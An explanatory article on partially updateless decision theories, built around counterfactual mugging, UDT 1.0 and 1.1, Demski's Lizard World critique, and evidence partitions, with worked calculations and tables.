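# Partially updateless decision theories: choosing what to update on

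## What does it mean to decide without updating?

A partially updateless decision theory is a rule for choosing under uncertainty in which an agent revises its probabilities using only some of what it has learned. It lies between updateful theories, in which the agent revises its probabilities using everything it learns and then picks the action that looks best, and updateless theories, in which the agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything.

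Partially updateless theories belong to decision theory, the study of rational choice. They build on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a proposal that Wei Dai posted in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Dai's rule does not update at all. Partially updateless theories try to keep its advantages while relying less on the agent's initial beliefs.

### Probabilities, expected utility and policies

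Decision theorists describe an agent's uncertainty with probabilities and its aims with utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Take a bet on a fair coin that loses $10 on heads and wins $100 on tails. If the agent values every dollar equally, the bet is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45.

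New information changes probabilities through conditioning. The probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. For example, a fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, but with probability 1/3 given that the number is even. The agent removes every possibility that contradicts what it has learned and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. The standard rule of learning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls conditionalisation, requires an agent that becomes certain of B to adopt the probabilities it previously held conditional on B. In this literature, updating means following this rule and then deciding by the new probabilities. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it started from, before it took any evidence into account.

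A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. "Take an umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it at home if the sky is clear" is a policy. With two observations and two actions, there are four possible policies. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, count the agent's memories as part of the observation, so a policy can respond to an entire history.

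### Counterfactual mugging

In most situations it makes no difference whether an agent picks the best policy in advance or the best action on the spot. In 2009, Vladimir Nesov described an exception, which he named *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega explains the setup and asks for the $10.

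| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Expected value under the prior | Expected value given heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after heads | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 | −$10 |
| Refuse after heads | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The policy of paying is the $45 bet described above, except that the agent learns of the bet only after losing it. Nesov's version, which used stakes of $100 and $10,000, rules out two easy ways to justify paying. The game happens only once, so the agent cannot earn a reputation by paying. The agent also could not have signed a contract beforehand, because it did not know about the game until the coin had landed.

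The same structure appears in ordinary games of hidden information, without Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example with cards. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. If she shows low cards for this reason and Bob knows it, he will take any hidden card to be high. She will then lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at ½, and she loses 25 cents every time. Alice with a low card is in the same position as the agent after heads, because hiding the card costs her 25 cents and would only help her if she had drawn a high card, which she knows she didn't.

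### Why the two standard theories refuse

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both recommend maximising expected utility, but they use different probabilities. EDT uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the action, while CDT counts only what the action would cause. The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. EDT favours taking only the closed box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is there. CDT favours taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed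 box and taking both yields $1,000 more either way.

The difference does not affect the agent's choice in counterfactual mugging. Both theories, as usually stated, use probabilities conditional on everything the agent has observed. After heads, paying neither causes the agent to receive $100 nor gives evidence that it will, because Omega offered the $100 only after tails. The agent therefore keeps its $10 under both theories.

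The same agents would have answered differently earlier on. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, an EDT agent that can bind itself before it learns how the coin fell will bind itself to pay, provided it regards its choice as correlated with Omega's prediction. A CDT agent will do so only if it gets the chance before Omega scans it. After the scan, its commitment can no longer cause the prediction, so it declines even if the coin is still covered. These verdicts assume the agent is sure that it is not the simulation Omega runs to make the prediction. An agent that seriously doubts this might pay under CDT or EDT, because its answer could be what earns the $100.

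### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) leaves out the step at which the agent discards the tails branch, a branch being one of the ways things could have gone according to the prior. Write o for an observation, a for an action, π for the agent's policy, u for utility and E for an expected value calculated from the prior. An EDT agent that has observed o chooses the action a that maximises

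E( u | o, a )

Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, drops the observation from the condition and asks about the agent's response to it:

π(o) = the action a that maximises E( u | π(o) = a )

"My response to heads is to pay" is a different proposition from "the coin landed heads and I am paying". The first can be true even if the coin lands tails, and Omega's prediction depends on whether it is true. Conditional on the first proposition, tails still has a probability of one half, and if the coin lands tails the agent collects $100. The expected value of paying is $45 and that of refusing is zero, so the agent pays, even if it has never made a promise or thought about Omega before.

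UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate an agent's responses to different observations. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second time and asks again. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and a mismatch earns nothing. The agent remembers these rules throughout. "First time" and "second time" are different observations, and under UDT 1.0 the agent chooses its response to each one separately, relying on a guess about the other. If it gives probability q to the other response being green, then green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q), so red is better whenever q is below one third. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore press red both times, confirming its expectation but earning $5 instead of $10.

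Dai had assumed that choosing each response well would produce a good overall policy, because the theory already accounted for correlations between the agent's choices, but then found a counterexample. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) explains the failure in terms of game theory. The agent in each situation is like a separate player, and all the players want the same thing. They can still settle into an equilibrium where no player gains by changing their own move alone, although a joint change would leave all of them better off.

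Dai's repair in 2010, UDT 1.1, was to choose the moves together:

π = the policy that maximises E( u | the agent's policy is π )

The agent finds the policy that is best under the prior and does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. In the button case there are four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent presses green.

### Not updating is different from not knowing

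Despite the name, the formulas don't imply that an updateless agent ignores what it sees or would rather not look. A policy is a function of observations and may respond to every detail of them, but the agent judges policies by a probability distribution that stays fixed.

Suppose that after the coin has landed heads, but before Omega asks for money, a bystander offers the agent a dollar for correctly saying which way it fell. The policy "report the side you see" earns a dollar in both branches, so an updateless agent says "heads". An agent that had not seen the coin would be right only half the time. The updateless agent then pays Omega, even though it knows the coin landed heads. Diffractor writes that "Observations are for locating yourself", meaning that the agent uses them to find which entry of its policy to act on.

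Dai's original post gives a fuller example. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, with a logarithmic score that rewards accuracy. An updateful agent starts at 5/10 and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red. The updateless agent keeps one fixed distribution over all the orders in which the balls might be drawn, and looks for the function from past draws to predictions with the highest average score. That function is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. Both agents therefore make the same predictions at every draw, although the updateless agent never revises its probabilities.

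The two methods agree when a problem meets two conditions. Under the prior, the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation, equal to the probability of that observation times the average utility in the worlds where the agent makes it. The first condition is that the agent's policy does not influence how likely each observation is, and the second is that each term depends only on the response to its own observation. The agent can then maximise each term separately, which is the same as conditioning on the observation and picking the best action. The urn satisfies both conditions. Counterfactual mugging breaks the second, because the payoff in the tails term depends on the response to heads. Accordingly, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) says that conditioning on the observation is usually the best policy, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Updateless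 decision theories* says that the two principles yield identical policies in normal problems.

This misreading is common enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on a closely related theory, objected to it in the discussion under Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Yudkowsky said that learning is just reacting to new information the way one's past self would have wanted, and that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything. Soto accepted the correction. On Soto's account, an updateless agent uses its prior to decide whether a later action should depend on information it receives later. It often lets the action depend on that information, but it may not if other agents could exploit the dependence.

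### The earlier self, and the case for refusing

The main reason to decide without updating is to agree with one's earlier self. LessWrong compares the mugging with impatience, in which someone values $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, yet from a year away clearly prefers to wait the extra week for the $200. The preference changes only because the date does. Similarly, CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to pay before the toss, but refuse after it if they haven't. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered that it might end up in this situation, so it doesn't need contracts or promises to itself. The "earlier self" may be hypothetical, since Nesov's agent never considered the mugging in advance. But the prior has to cover the situation, and *Embedded Agency* states explicitly that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible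 situation.

Many people still think the rational thing is to keep the $10. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, states this intuition as the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the state of the world, and of what each action will yield, should take the action that yields most. An agent that has seen heads is in that position. MacAskill's target was functional decision theory, a relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. In his example, an agent must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box. If it had predicted left, it would have left that box empty. Judged in advance, a policy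 of taking the left box saves $100 and almost never kills anyone. But the agent standing in front of the bomb can see that this is the rare case in which taking the left box is fatal. Recommending the left box is much harder than recommending that an agent give up $10, though the argument from the prior is the same in both cases.

Critics of CDT complain that its agents end up poorer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem and still hold that taking one box is irrational. In the mugging, this would mean that it is good to be someone who pays, but foolish to pay. The two camps may therefore be answering different questions.

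Refusing doesn't have to involve a broken plan either. A commenter on Soto's post pointed to what philosophers call sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts its own later decisions and plans around them. Such an agent foresees that it will refuse Omega, never plans to pay, and refuses, so it is dynamically consistent by the usual definition. Dai replied with a different test, which is whether the agent would rewrite itself if it could. Before the toss, this agent would rewrite itself into one that pays. Good planning does not answer this objection, which is stronger because it concerns whether the agent endorses its own way of deciding.

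How serious the charge is depends on whether losses that arise only because the agent could not bind itself should count against a decision rule. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that they should not. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) examines what this defence would imply for other debates in decision theory and concludes that it should be given up. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that refuses to pay suffers this kind of loss if it follows EDT, or if it follows CDT and could have acted before the scan. Either agent would have taken the $45 bet if it had been able to commit in time.

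## What goes wrong if an agent never updates?

An agent that never updates keeps weighing possibilities it knows are false. In counterfactual mugging, this costs it $10 once. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Abram Demski, 2024) argues that the losses can grow without limit, and that updatelessness can stop an agent from acting on what it has learned.

### One coin, every week

Demski starts with the usual mugging, but with stakes of $100 and $10,000. The coin lands heads, and the agent pays $100. A week later Omega asks for another $100, explaining that it is still using the same toss. It will return every week, forever. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have predicted what the agent would do after heads, and paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up $100.

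Under the prior, paying in any one week is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

The week number does not appear in this calculation. The agent has known since the first week that the coin landed heads, but under UDT it keeps using a probability of one half. Demski assumes that the agent values every dollar equally but gives less weight to later weeks, so that the total over infinitely many weeks is finite. The value of a policy is then $4,950 times the combined weight of the weeks in which the agent pays. Paying for a year and then stopping is better than never paying, but each extra week of paying adds value, so a UDT agent pays forever.

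After a hundred weeks the agent has lost $10,000, and it knows it will never get anything back. Suppose Omega had tossed a new coin each week instead. The expected gain over a hundred weeks, ignoring the discount for later weeks, would be the same $495,000. But the agent would end up poorer only if all hundred tosses landed heads, because a single $10,000 prize covers 99 payments of $100. The chance of that is less than one in a million trillion trillion, compared with one half when a single coin decides every week. A UDT agent that values every dollar equally treats the two arrangements as equally good. Many people would be happy to pay if the coin were new each week, but reluctant to keep paying on the old one.

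That reluctance is a weak argument by itself. Under the post, one commenter thought UDT gave a perfectly good answer, and another saw no difference between this case and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The arithmetic supports them, because the agent learns nothing relevant after the first week. Anyone who thinks it should pay once therefore needs a further reason for it to stop. Demski tries to supply one by replacing the coin with a binary digit of pi, since it is harder to feel that the digit could have been different. This made a difference to one commenter, who would pay every time with the coin but leaned towards never paying with the digit. Demski eventually accepted that the repeated mugging persuades only people who already share the intuition, and that a different example, Lizard World, makes the point better.

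### Lizard World

Suppose an agent's prior gives it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World, which is run by lizards. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They give a large reward to any agent whose policy, including its policy for Earth, agrees with updateful decision theory. They must exempt the agent's response to their offer, because changing what it does on Earth to earn a reward in Lizard World is itself updateless behaviour.

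The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega offers the ordinary mugging and asks for $10. Updateful theories recommend refusing, so the lizards would reward an agent that refuses. Let p be the prior probability of Omega's game on Earth, ε the prior probability of Lizard World, and R the lizards' reward. Under the prior, paying contributes p × $45 and refusing contributes ε × R. The agent refuses if

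ε × R > p × $45

With even odds, any reward above $45 is enough to make the agent refuse. If the prior gives Lizard World only one chance in a million and the rest to Omega's game, the reward has to exceed $45 × 999,999, or about $45 million. For a reward of $100 million, refusing has an expected value of about $100 and paying about $45. The agent therefore keeps its $10, although it can see that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards.

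These figures make UDT look better than it should, because they assume that the agent was nearly certain from the start that it would meet Omega. A more realistic agent would have thought the meeting very unlikely, and then a much smaller reward can outweigh the mugging.

| Prior probability of Omega's game | Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward above which the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
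| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | $45 |
| 999,999 in a million | 1 in a million | $44,999,955 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | $45 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 4.5 cents |

The lizards' offer is also a counterfactual mugging. The agent gives up something on Earth for the sake of a world it knows it is not in, just as it gives Omega $10 for the sake of the world where the coin landed tails. But the two muggings conflict, and the agent goes along with the one that offers more expected money under its prior.

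Lizards could also reward agents for ignoring fire alarms on Earth. If the reward were large enough, a UDT agent would hear the alarm, know that the building was on fire, and stay in its chair. UDT can fail to learn in the sense that the agent takes in information but doesn't act on it. The updateless agent that predicted draws from an urn did act on what it learned, because its score for each prediction depended only on that prediction. In the lizards' world, the payoff depends on how the agent responds in a different world. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives another example of this contrast, in which an updateless agent acts on what it learns as long as each hypothesis concerns only its own world.

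### Why the agent needs a broad prior

This is hard to fix by removing the lizards from the prior, because an agent that has to find out which world it is in must begin by giving some probability to a great many worlds. Conditioning only rescales existing probabilities, so if the agent starts out giving a world probability zero, no evidence will ever persuade it that it lives there. Demski mentions the Solomonoff distribution, a prior that covers every world a computer program could generate and favours those with shorter programs. It gives many absurd worlds a small but not negligible probability.

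This breadth is mostly harmless for an updateful agent, which stops taking the absurd worlds into account once its observations contradict them. A UDT agent never drops them. It needs a broad prior to recognise the world it is in, but a broad prior also includes worlds in which somebody rewards it for acting as if it were somewhere else.

An agent that never updates also fails if its prior is too narrow. *Embedded Agency* points out that real agents have to think of new possibilities as they go along, so the agent's earlier self does not know enough to make all the decisions in advance.

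One objection in the comments on Demski's post was that a broad prior should also contain anti-lizards, who punish whatever the lizards reward, and that the two might cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated his original claim that UDT with a broad prior will probably not learn. His weaker claim is that, unless somebody designs the prior to avoid it, there will probably be many situations in which imaginary alternatives influence the agent more than what it knows about its own branch. For the lizards and anti-lizards to cancel out, their probabilities would have to be nearly equal. Suppose that both offer $45 billion, the lizards have a probability of one in a million, and the agent was otherwise sure of meeting Omega. The agent then pays only if the anti-lizards' probability is at least 99.9% of the lizards'. If it is higher than the lizards', the agent pays largely because of the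 anti-lizards.

The other objection was that updateful agents have the same problem. Someone might start out fairly confident that a God who never intervenes in the world will reward them after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski accepts that this can happen, but thinks an updateful agent has better protection against it:

- Evidence can count against the hypothesis, because each hypothesis comes with predictions.
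- A prior that favours simplicity penalises a hypothesis for complicated claims about apples and the afterlife.
- The agent's designers can correct its estimates of how valuable different actions are.

A UDT agent facing Lizard World never changes the prior weight it gives the lizards, whatever evidence or feedback it receives. Favouring simpler hypotheses might help, since a hypothesis about lizards who care about Earth has to specify Earth, which makes it more complex. But lizards who care about behaviour in every world are simpler to describe, and they may still influence what the agent does here. If utility is bounded, these lizards have to spread their rewards over more worlds, which weakens the incentive on Earth, though they could avoid this by rewarding only agents that refuse muggings everywhere. It is unclear how much protection simplicity gives, so the objection succeeds only in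 part. Updateful agents can also start with a bad prior, but they have more ways to recover from one.

Designers could also keep the broad prior and rule out only strong dependence between branches. Demski compares this with a standard assumption in learning theory, that the environment contains no deadly traps. Theorists who study exploration often assume this because an agent that might die from a single wrong move cannot safely explore. Nobody believes the real world is free of traps, and Demski concedes that it does not seem to rule out strong dependence between branches either. An agent built to assume there is no such dependence would be certain of something its designers had no evidence for.

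### Where does the right prior come from?

Discussions of UDT usually say that it pays in counterfactual mugging, without mentioning lizards. They can do so because they assume a prior that matches the story. The agent is sure that Omega exists, is honest and predicts perfectly, and is unsure only about the coin. It is as if somebody had created the agent with these beliefs just before it met Omega.

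Demski asks how an agent could have come to have such a prior. A real agent is confident that it faces this particular problem because it has already learned a fair amount about the world. The textbook answer applies only if nothing else in the agent's prior favors a different decision. Demski thinks this is a large assumption, and that a UDT agent with a broad prior is unlikely to satisfy it.

People who present Newcomb's problem often add that Omega has played the game many times and has never been wrong. Demski considers this track record important because it is how an agent could find out what problem it faces. An updateful agent that sees the record becomes confident in Omega's predictions and decides accordingly. A UDT agent sees the same record but still chooses its policy using the probabilities it had before seeing the record.

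In the counterfactual mugging, the coin has already landed heads. To apply UDT, the theorist has to reset the probability of tails to one half while still assuming that Omega exists and is honest. The online discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* presents this as a dilemma. The agent comes to believe in Omega only when it meets Omega. If it updates on the meeting, "why not update on the result of the coin-flip?" If it doesn't, it has to choose the best policy under its original prior, and that policy depends on how likely an anti-mugger is, meaning someone who pays people for refusing Omega. One participant held that an agent with a broad prior pays because muggers are more likely than anti-muggers. The person who started the discussion doubted that anyone knew enough to say what UDT would recommend under a realistic prior.

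The reply in that discussion was that a thought experiment tests one feature of a decision theory, and everyone agrees to disregard other situations. Making Omega trustworthy is meant to exclude those situations, and if anti-muggers get in anyway, one should change the thought experiment. This is reasonable for comparing theories, and the mugging does isolate how each theory treats a coin whose result the agent already knows, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do outside the thought experiment. The reply also implies that the agent that pays in the textbook case is only partially updateless. Its prior takes Omega for granted but leaves the coin open, so the theorist has already chosen some of the agent's evidence for it to update on and left out the rest.

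### A reason in the prior and a good reason

Demski has an imaginary opponent defend UDT by denying that the agent has made any mistake about the lizards. A UDT agent takes the action that is best in its own branch unless its prior gives it a good reason not to, which happens when the action affects another branch enough to be worth the sacrifice. Here, a one-in-a-million chance of $100 million is worth $100, and the agent gives up a $45 bet to get it. Demanding that it eventually ignore the lizards means demanding that it ignore a good reason. Anyone who pays Omega has already agreed to give up money for the sake of a world they know is not the actual one, so it would be odd for them to object to the agent doing the same for a world with lizards.

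The opponent adds that the agent cannot do better than its prior, which is the most accurate description of reality it can give. Work by Ben Levinstein supports this. When an agent rates possible sets of beliefs by how well it expects to do if it acts on them, it tends to rate its own beliefs highest. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain will expect to do better by planning for 70% than for 40%. If the agent updates anyway, its earlier self would have wanted to rewrite it so that it didn't.

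Demski replies that Levinstein's result covers only beliefs that the agent can write down in full. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, without knowing what they are. She may think the same of her own future beliefs. The opponent answers that Alice doesn't need to replace her prior because it already allows for this, since she will use Bob's information when she gets it. But she would then have to represent in advance every detailed set of beliefs that she might come to trust, which may be impossible if those beliefs are at least as complex as her present ones.

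The main reply is that, in Demski's words, "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'." Demski agrees that for an agent that trusts its prior, being updateless is best whenever updating is best, and in some other cases too. In an invented problem the agent should trust its prior, because whoever invented the problem made the prior correct. But in a broad prior, the lizards have their one chance in a million only because the agent had not yet learned anything that would rule them out.

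The opponent's claim that a UDT agent would never want to rewrite itself is also unproved. Demski knows of no theorem that shows it, and suspects the claim is false for broad priors. If a person can see that such an agent has trouble learning, the agent may see it too and change the way it decides. This too is a guess about how a badly informed agent would behave.

The remaining difficulty is dismissing Lizard World without also dismissing tails. The agent on Earth knows that Lizard World is not actual, but it knows just as well that the coin did not land tails. If that knowledge were enough to dismiss a possibility, the agent would keep its $10 in counterfactual mugging, as an agent that updates does. Demski suggests that the probability of one half for the coin is correct in a way that the lizards' probability is not, because the toss belongs to a long series in which about half the results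 are tails. A commenter agreed that there may be facts about what a prior should contain, but thought that finding them was a task for philosophy and had little to do with learning. Demski also considers Eventual Learning, a requirement that the agent eventually update on everything it has observed. An agent that met this requirement would in time ignore Lizard World, but it would also stop paying Omega for the old coin toss.

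## What exactly is a partially updateless agent?

To pay Omega and still ignore the lizards, an agent has to update on being on Earth but not on how the coin fell. A precise definition starts with a partition, which divides the possible worlds into cells so that each world is in exactly one cell. Logicians use partitions to model knowledge, as in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford. In this model, an agent knows which cell it is in but cannot distinguish between the worlds in that cell, so it has to act the same way in all of them.

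A partially updateless agent needs two partitions. Its observation partition groups together the worlds in which it observes the same thing. Its evidence partition is usually coarser, merging some of those groups. The agent sets its probabilities by the evidence partition, but its action can depend on everything it observes.

### A definition

Suppose the agent makes one decision in each possible world and has observed o. It then does the following:

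1. It works out which cell C of its evidence partition it is in.
2. It conditions its prior on C and on nothing else.
3. It finds the best policy by the resulting probabilities.
4. It takes the action that this policy assigns to o.

In the notation used for UDT, step 3 is

π = the policy that maximises E( u | C, the agent's policy is π )

The evidence partition must not separate two worlds in which the agent observes the same thing, or the agent could not carry out step 1.

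This definition is a reconstruction. The partition model of knowledge is standard, the choice of a whole policy comes from UDT 1.1, and Martín Soto has described agents that commit not to update on certain facts. The additions are the formula that combines these ideas, the requirement that the agent's observation reveal its cell, and the assumption of one decision per world. An agent that presses a button twice in the same world would need cells of situations instead of worlds.

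The coarsest partition puts every world in a single cell. The agent learns nothing from being in that cell, so it follows UDT 1.1. With the finest partition it can use, which has one cell for each observation, the agent conditions on everything it has learned. It still chooses a policy, but normally only one entry of that policy affects the payoff within the cell, so it behaves like an updateful agent.

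Every partition except the finest requires the agent to remember its prior. CDT and EDT agents need only their current probabilities to decide. Demski's *Coherent Care* considers this a real drawback of UDT, because the agent must supply a prior that the decision problem doesn't. The essay also uses partitions for a different purpose, to divide worlds by what the agent might care about.

### Five ways to treat the lizards

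The Lizard World example shows how the evidence partition affects what the agent does. Suppose the prior gives probability ¼ to Earth with heads, ¼ to Earth with tails and ½ to Lizard World, where the lizards pay $100 to an agent that would refuse Omega on Earth. There are five ways to partition three worlds. The table shows what the agent does on Earth after heads under each one.

| What the agent updates on | Worlds it still considers | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Decision |
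|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | $22.50 | $50.00 | Refuses |
| Whether it is on Earth | Earth with heads, Earth with tails | $45.00 | $0.00 | Pays |
| Whether it is on Earth with tails | Earth with heads, Lizard World | −$3.33 | $66.67 | Refuses |
| Whether it is on Earth with heads | Earth with heads | −$10.00 | $0.00 | Refuses |
| Everything | Earth with heads | −$10.00 | $0.00 | Refuses |

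Only one of the five agents pays. The fully updateless agent refuses because of the lizards, and the fully updateful agent refuses because it knows that the coin landed heads. A partially updateless agent can therefore do something that neither extreme would do, so it is not always a compromise between them.

### Choosing a policy is not enough

Conditioning on less evidence and choosing a policy instead of an action are separate changes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that an agent needs both, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, puts $1 million in the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box when it sees the million there. An agent that always takes both boxes wins $11,000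 on average. An agent that takes only the second box when it sees the million, and both boxes otherwise, wins $990,010 on average.

Now suppose an agent chooses among policies after conditioning on the fact that the second box is full. Every policy now yields the million, and taking both boxes adds $1,000, so the agent picks the policy of taking both, which earns $11,000 on average. In MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, the agent's decision rule affects its payoff by two paths, one through its action and one through the prediction. Conditioning on the contents of the box blocks the path through the prediction. They found it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that has already conditioned on its observations gains anything by choosing a policy instead of an action.

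They also treat updating as a separate question from the choice between causal, evidential and functional decision theory, which gives six theories in all. An updateless form of causal decision theory takes one box in the transparent problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Updateless causal decision theory defects in this game even against an exact copy of itself, because its choice of policy does not physically cause the copy's choice. An evidence partition specifies what the agent updates on, but not whether it judges policies by causal, evidential or functional decision theory.

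The transparent problem also exposes a gap in the definition. If the predictor never errs, an agent whose policy is to take both boxes never sees the million. The cell "the box is full" then has probability zero given that policy, so the expected value in step 3 is undefined. This difficulty does not arise in counterfactual mugging, because the agent's policy does not affect the coin.

### The options do not form a line

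Soto pointed out that the options from fully updateful to fully updateless form a lattice rather than a single scale. Suppose an agent might learn three statements, p, q and r. It can commit not to update on any subset of them, including none or all, so there are eight possible commitments. An agent that ignores only p is more updateful than one that ignores both p and q. But the first agent is neither more nor less updateful than one that ignores only q, because each updates on a statement that the other ignores.

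In a lattice, any two options have a nearest option above them and a nearest option below them. Two agents with different evidence partitions can combine their evidence, which gives the coarsest partition that makes every distinction either of them makes. They can also keep only the evidence they share, which gives the finest partition that makes only distinctions they both make. If one agent ignores p and the other ignores q, combining their evidence gives an agent that ignores neither, while keeping only the shared evidence gives an agent that ignores both.

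Partitions allow more options than Soto's commitments. Two logically independent statements, p and q, give four possible worlds. An agent can ignore neither statement, only p, only q, or both, which makes four commitments, but four worlds can be partitioned in fifteen ways. One of the extra partitions describes an agent that updates only on whether p and q have the same truth value. A realistic agent could learn indefinitely many statements, so its lattice would be infinite.

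The question "how much should the agent update?" is therefore incomplete. In Lizard World, the agent pays Omega if it updates on whether it is on Earth, but refuses if it updates on whether it is on Earth and the coin landed tails. Neither partition is finer than the other. Even along a single path through the lattice, updating on more evidence can change the decision and then change it back. The agent refuses if it updates on nothing, pays if it updates on being on Earth, and refuses again if it also updates on the coin.

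### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues give a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the right evidence to use depends on the predictor. Omega's coin is biased, and every probability of heads from zero to one is equally likely. Omega first tosses the coin several times so that the agent can estimate the bias, and then makes the official toss. The stakes are the usual $10 and $100.

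Suppose there are ten demonstration flips. With this prior, an agent that has seen h heads in ten flips should give the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/12 of landing heads. After ten heads, that is 11/12. If the official flip has probability p of landing heads, and paying after heads guarantees the $100 after tails, then paying is worth

−$10 × p + $100 × (1 − p) = $100 − $110 × p

The value of paying is zero when p is 10/11. After ten heads, p is slightly higher than that, and paying is worth −$0.83. After nine heads, p is 10/12, and paying is worth $8.33.

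The agent's best policy depends on what Omega considers when the official flip lands tails. In version A, Omega asks only whether the agent would have paid after heads, given the demonstration flips it actually saw. The policy with the highest expected utility under the prior is then to pay unless all ten flips landed heads.

In version B, Omega considers every set of demonstration flips the agent might have seen and weights each by how likely it was before any flips. If the official flip lands tails, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total weight of the sets after which the agent would have paid on heads. Under the prior, every number of heads from zero to ten is equally likely, so ten heads has a weight of 1/11. The chance of ten heads followed by heads on the official flip is 1/12, so a policy of paying in that case costs about 83 cents on average. But the policy also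 raises Omega's chance of paying after tails by 1/11, whatever the demonstration showed. Since the official flip has an even chance of landing tails under the prior, this is worth ½ × 1/11 × $100, or about $4.55. The best policy is therefore to pay even after ten heads.

An agent that has updated on the ten heads refuses to pay in version B. It now expects to lose 11/12 × $10, or $9.17, by paying. It expects to gain only about 76 cents, because it gives tails a probability of 1/12 and Omega's average still gives ten heads a weight of only 1/11. By the same calculation, it refuses after any result with five or more heads.

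The table compares four agents across all possible demonstrations, with the values calculated from the prior.

| What the agent updates on | When it pays in version A | Value of version A | When it pays in version B | Value of version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After 0 to 9 heads | $45.08 | Always | $45.00 |
| Demonstration flips only | After 0 to 9 heads | $45.08 | After 0 to 4 heads | $21.59 |
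| Official flip only | Never | $0 | Never | $0 |
| Both | Never | $0 | Never | $0 |

The agents that update on only one kind of flip are the two incomparable options in Soto's lattice. The one that updates on the demonstration loses nothing in version A but more than half the available money in version B. The one that updates on the official flip loses everything in both versions. The amount of evidence an agent uses would therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do.

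Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT 1.1 acts as if it had updated on a piece of information exactly when Omega's counterfactual reasoning takes that information as given. Omega takes the demonstration flips as given in version A, so the agent should too, but in version B Omega averages over them, so the agent should decide as if it had not seen them. Thought experiments often leave such details open. *Coherent Care* lists several versions of the transparent Newcomb problem, which differ in whether the predictor looks at what the agent would do on seeing a full box, on seeing an empty box, in both cases, or on average across the two.

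### When a partition costs nothing

The two versions differ because of the two conditions under which updating agrees with UDT, applied here to cells instead of single observations. The agent's policy must not affect how likely each cell is, and the payoff inside a cell must depend only on the agent's responses there. If both hold, combining the best responses for each cell gives the policy UDT 1.1 would choose. Version A meets both conditions if the cells are the possible results of the demonstration. Version B fails the second, because the payoff after one result depends on what the agent would have done after the others.

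Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, makes a similar distinction in its entry on updateless theories. A problem is fair to an updateless theory if the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any sensory input. It is fair to an updateful theory only if the payoff depends solely on how the agent behaves given the input it actually received. For a partially updateless agent, the natural condition is that the payoff depends only on how the agent would behave given inputs in the same cell as the one it received. The agent can expect to do as well as UDT 1.1 when nothing outside a cell depends on what it does inside that cell.

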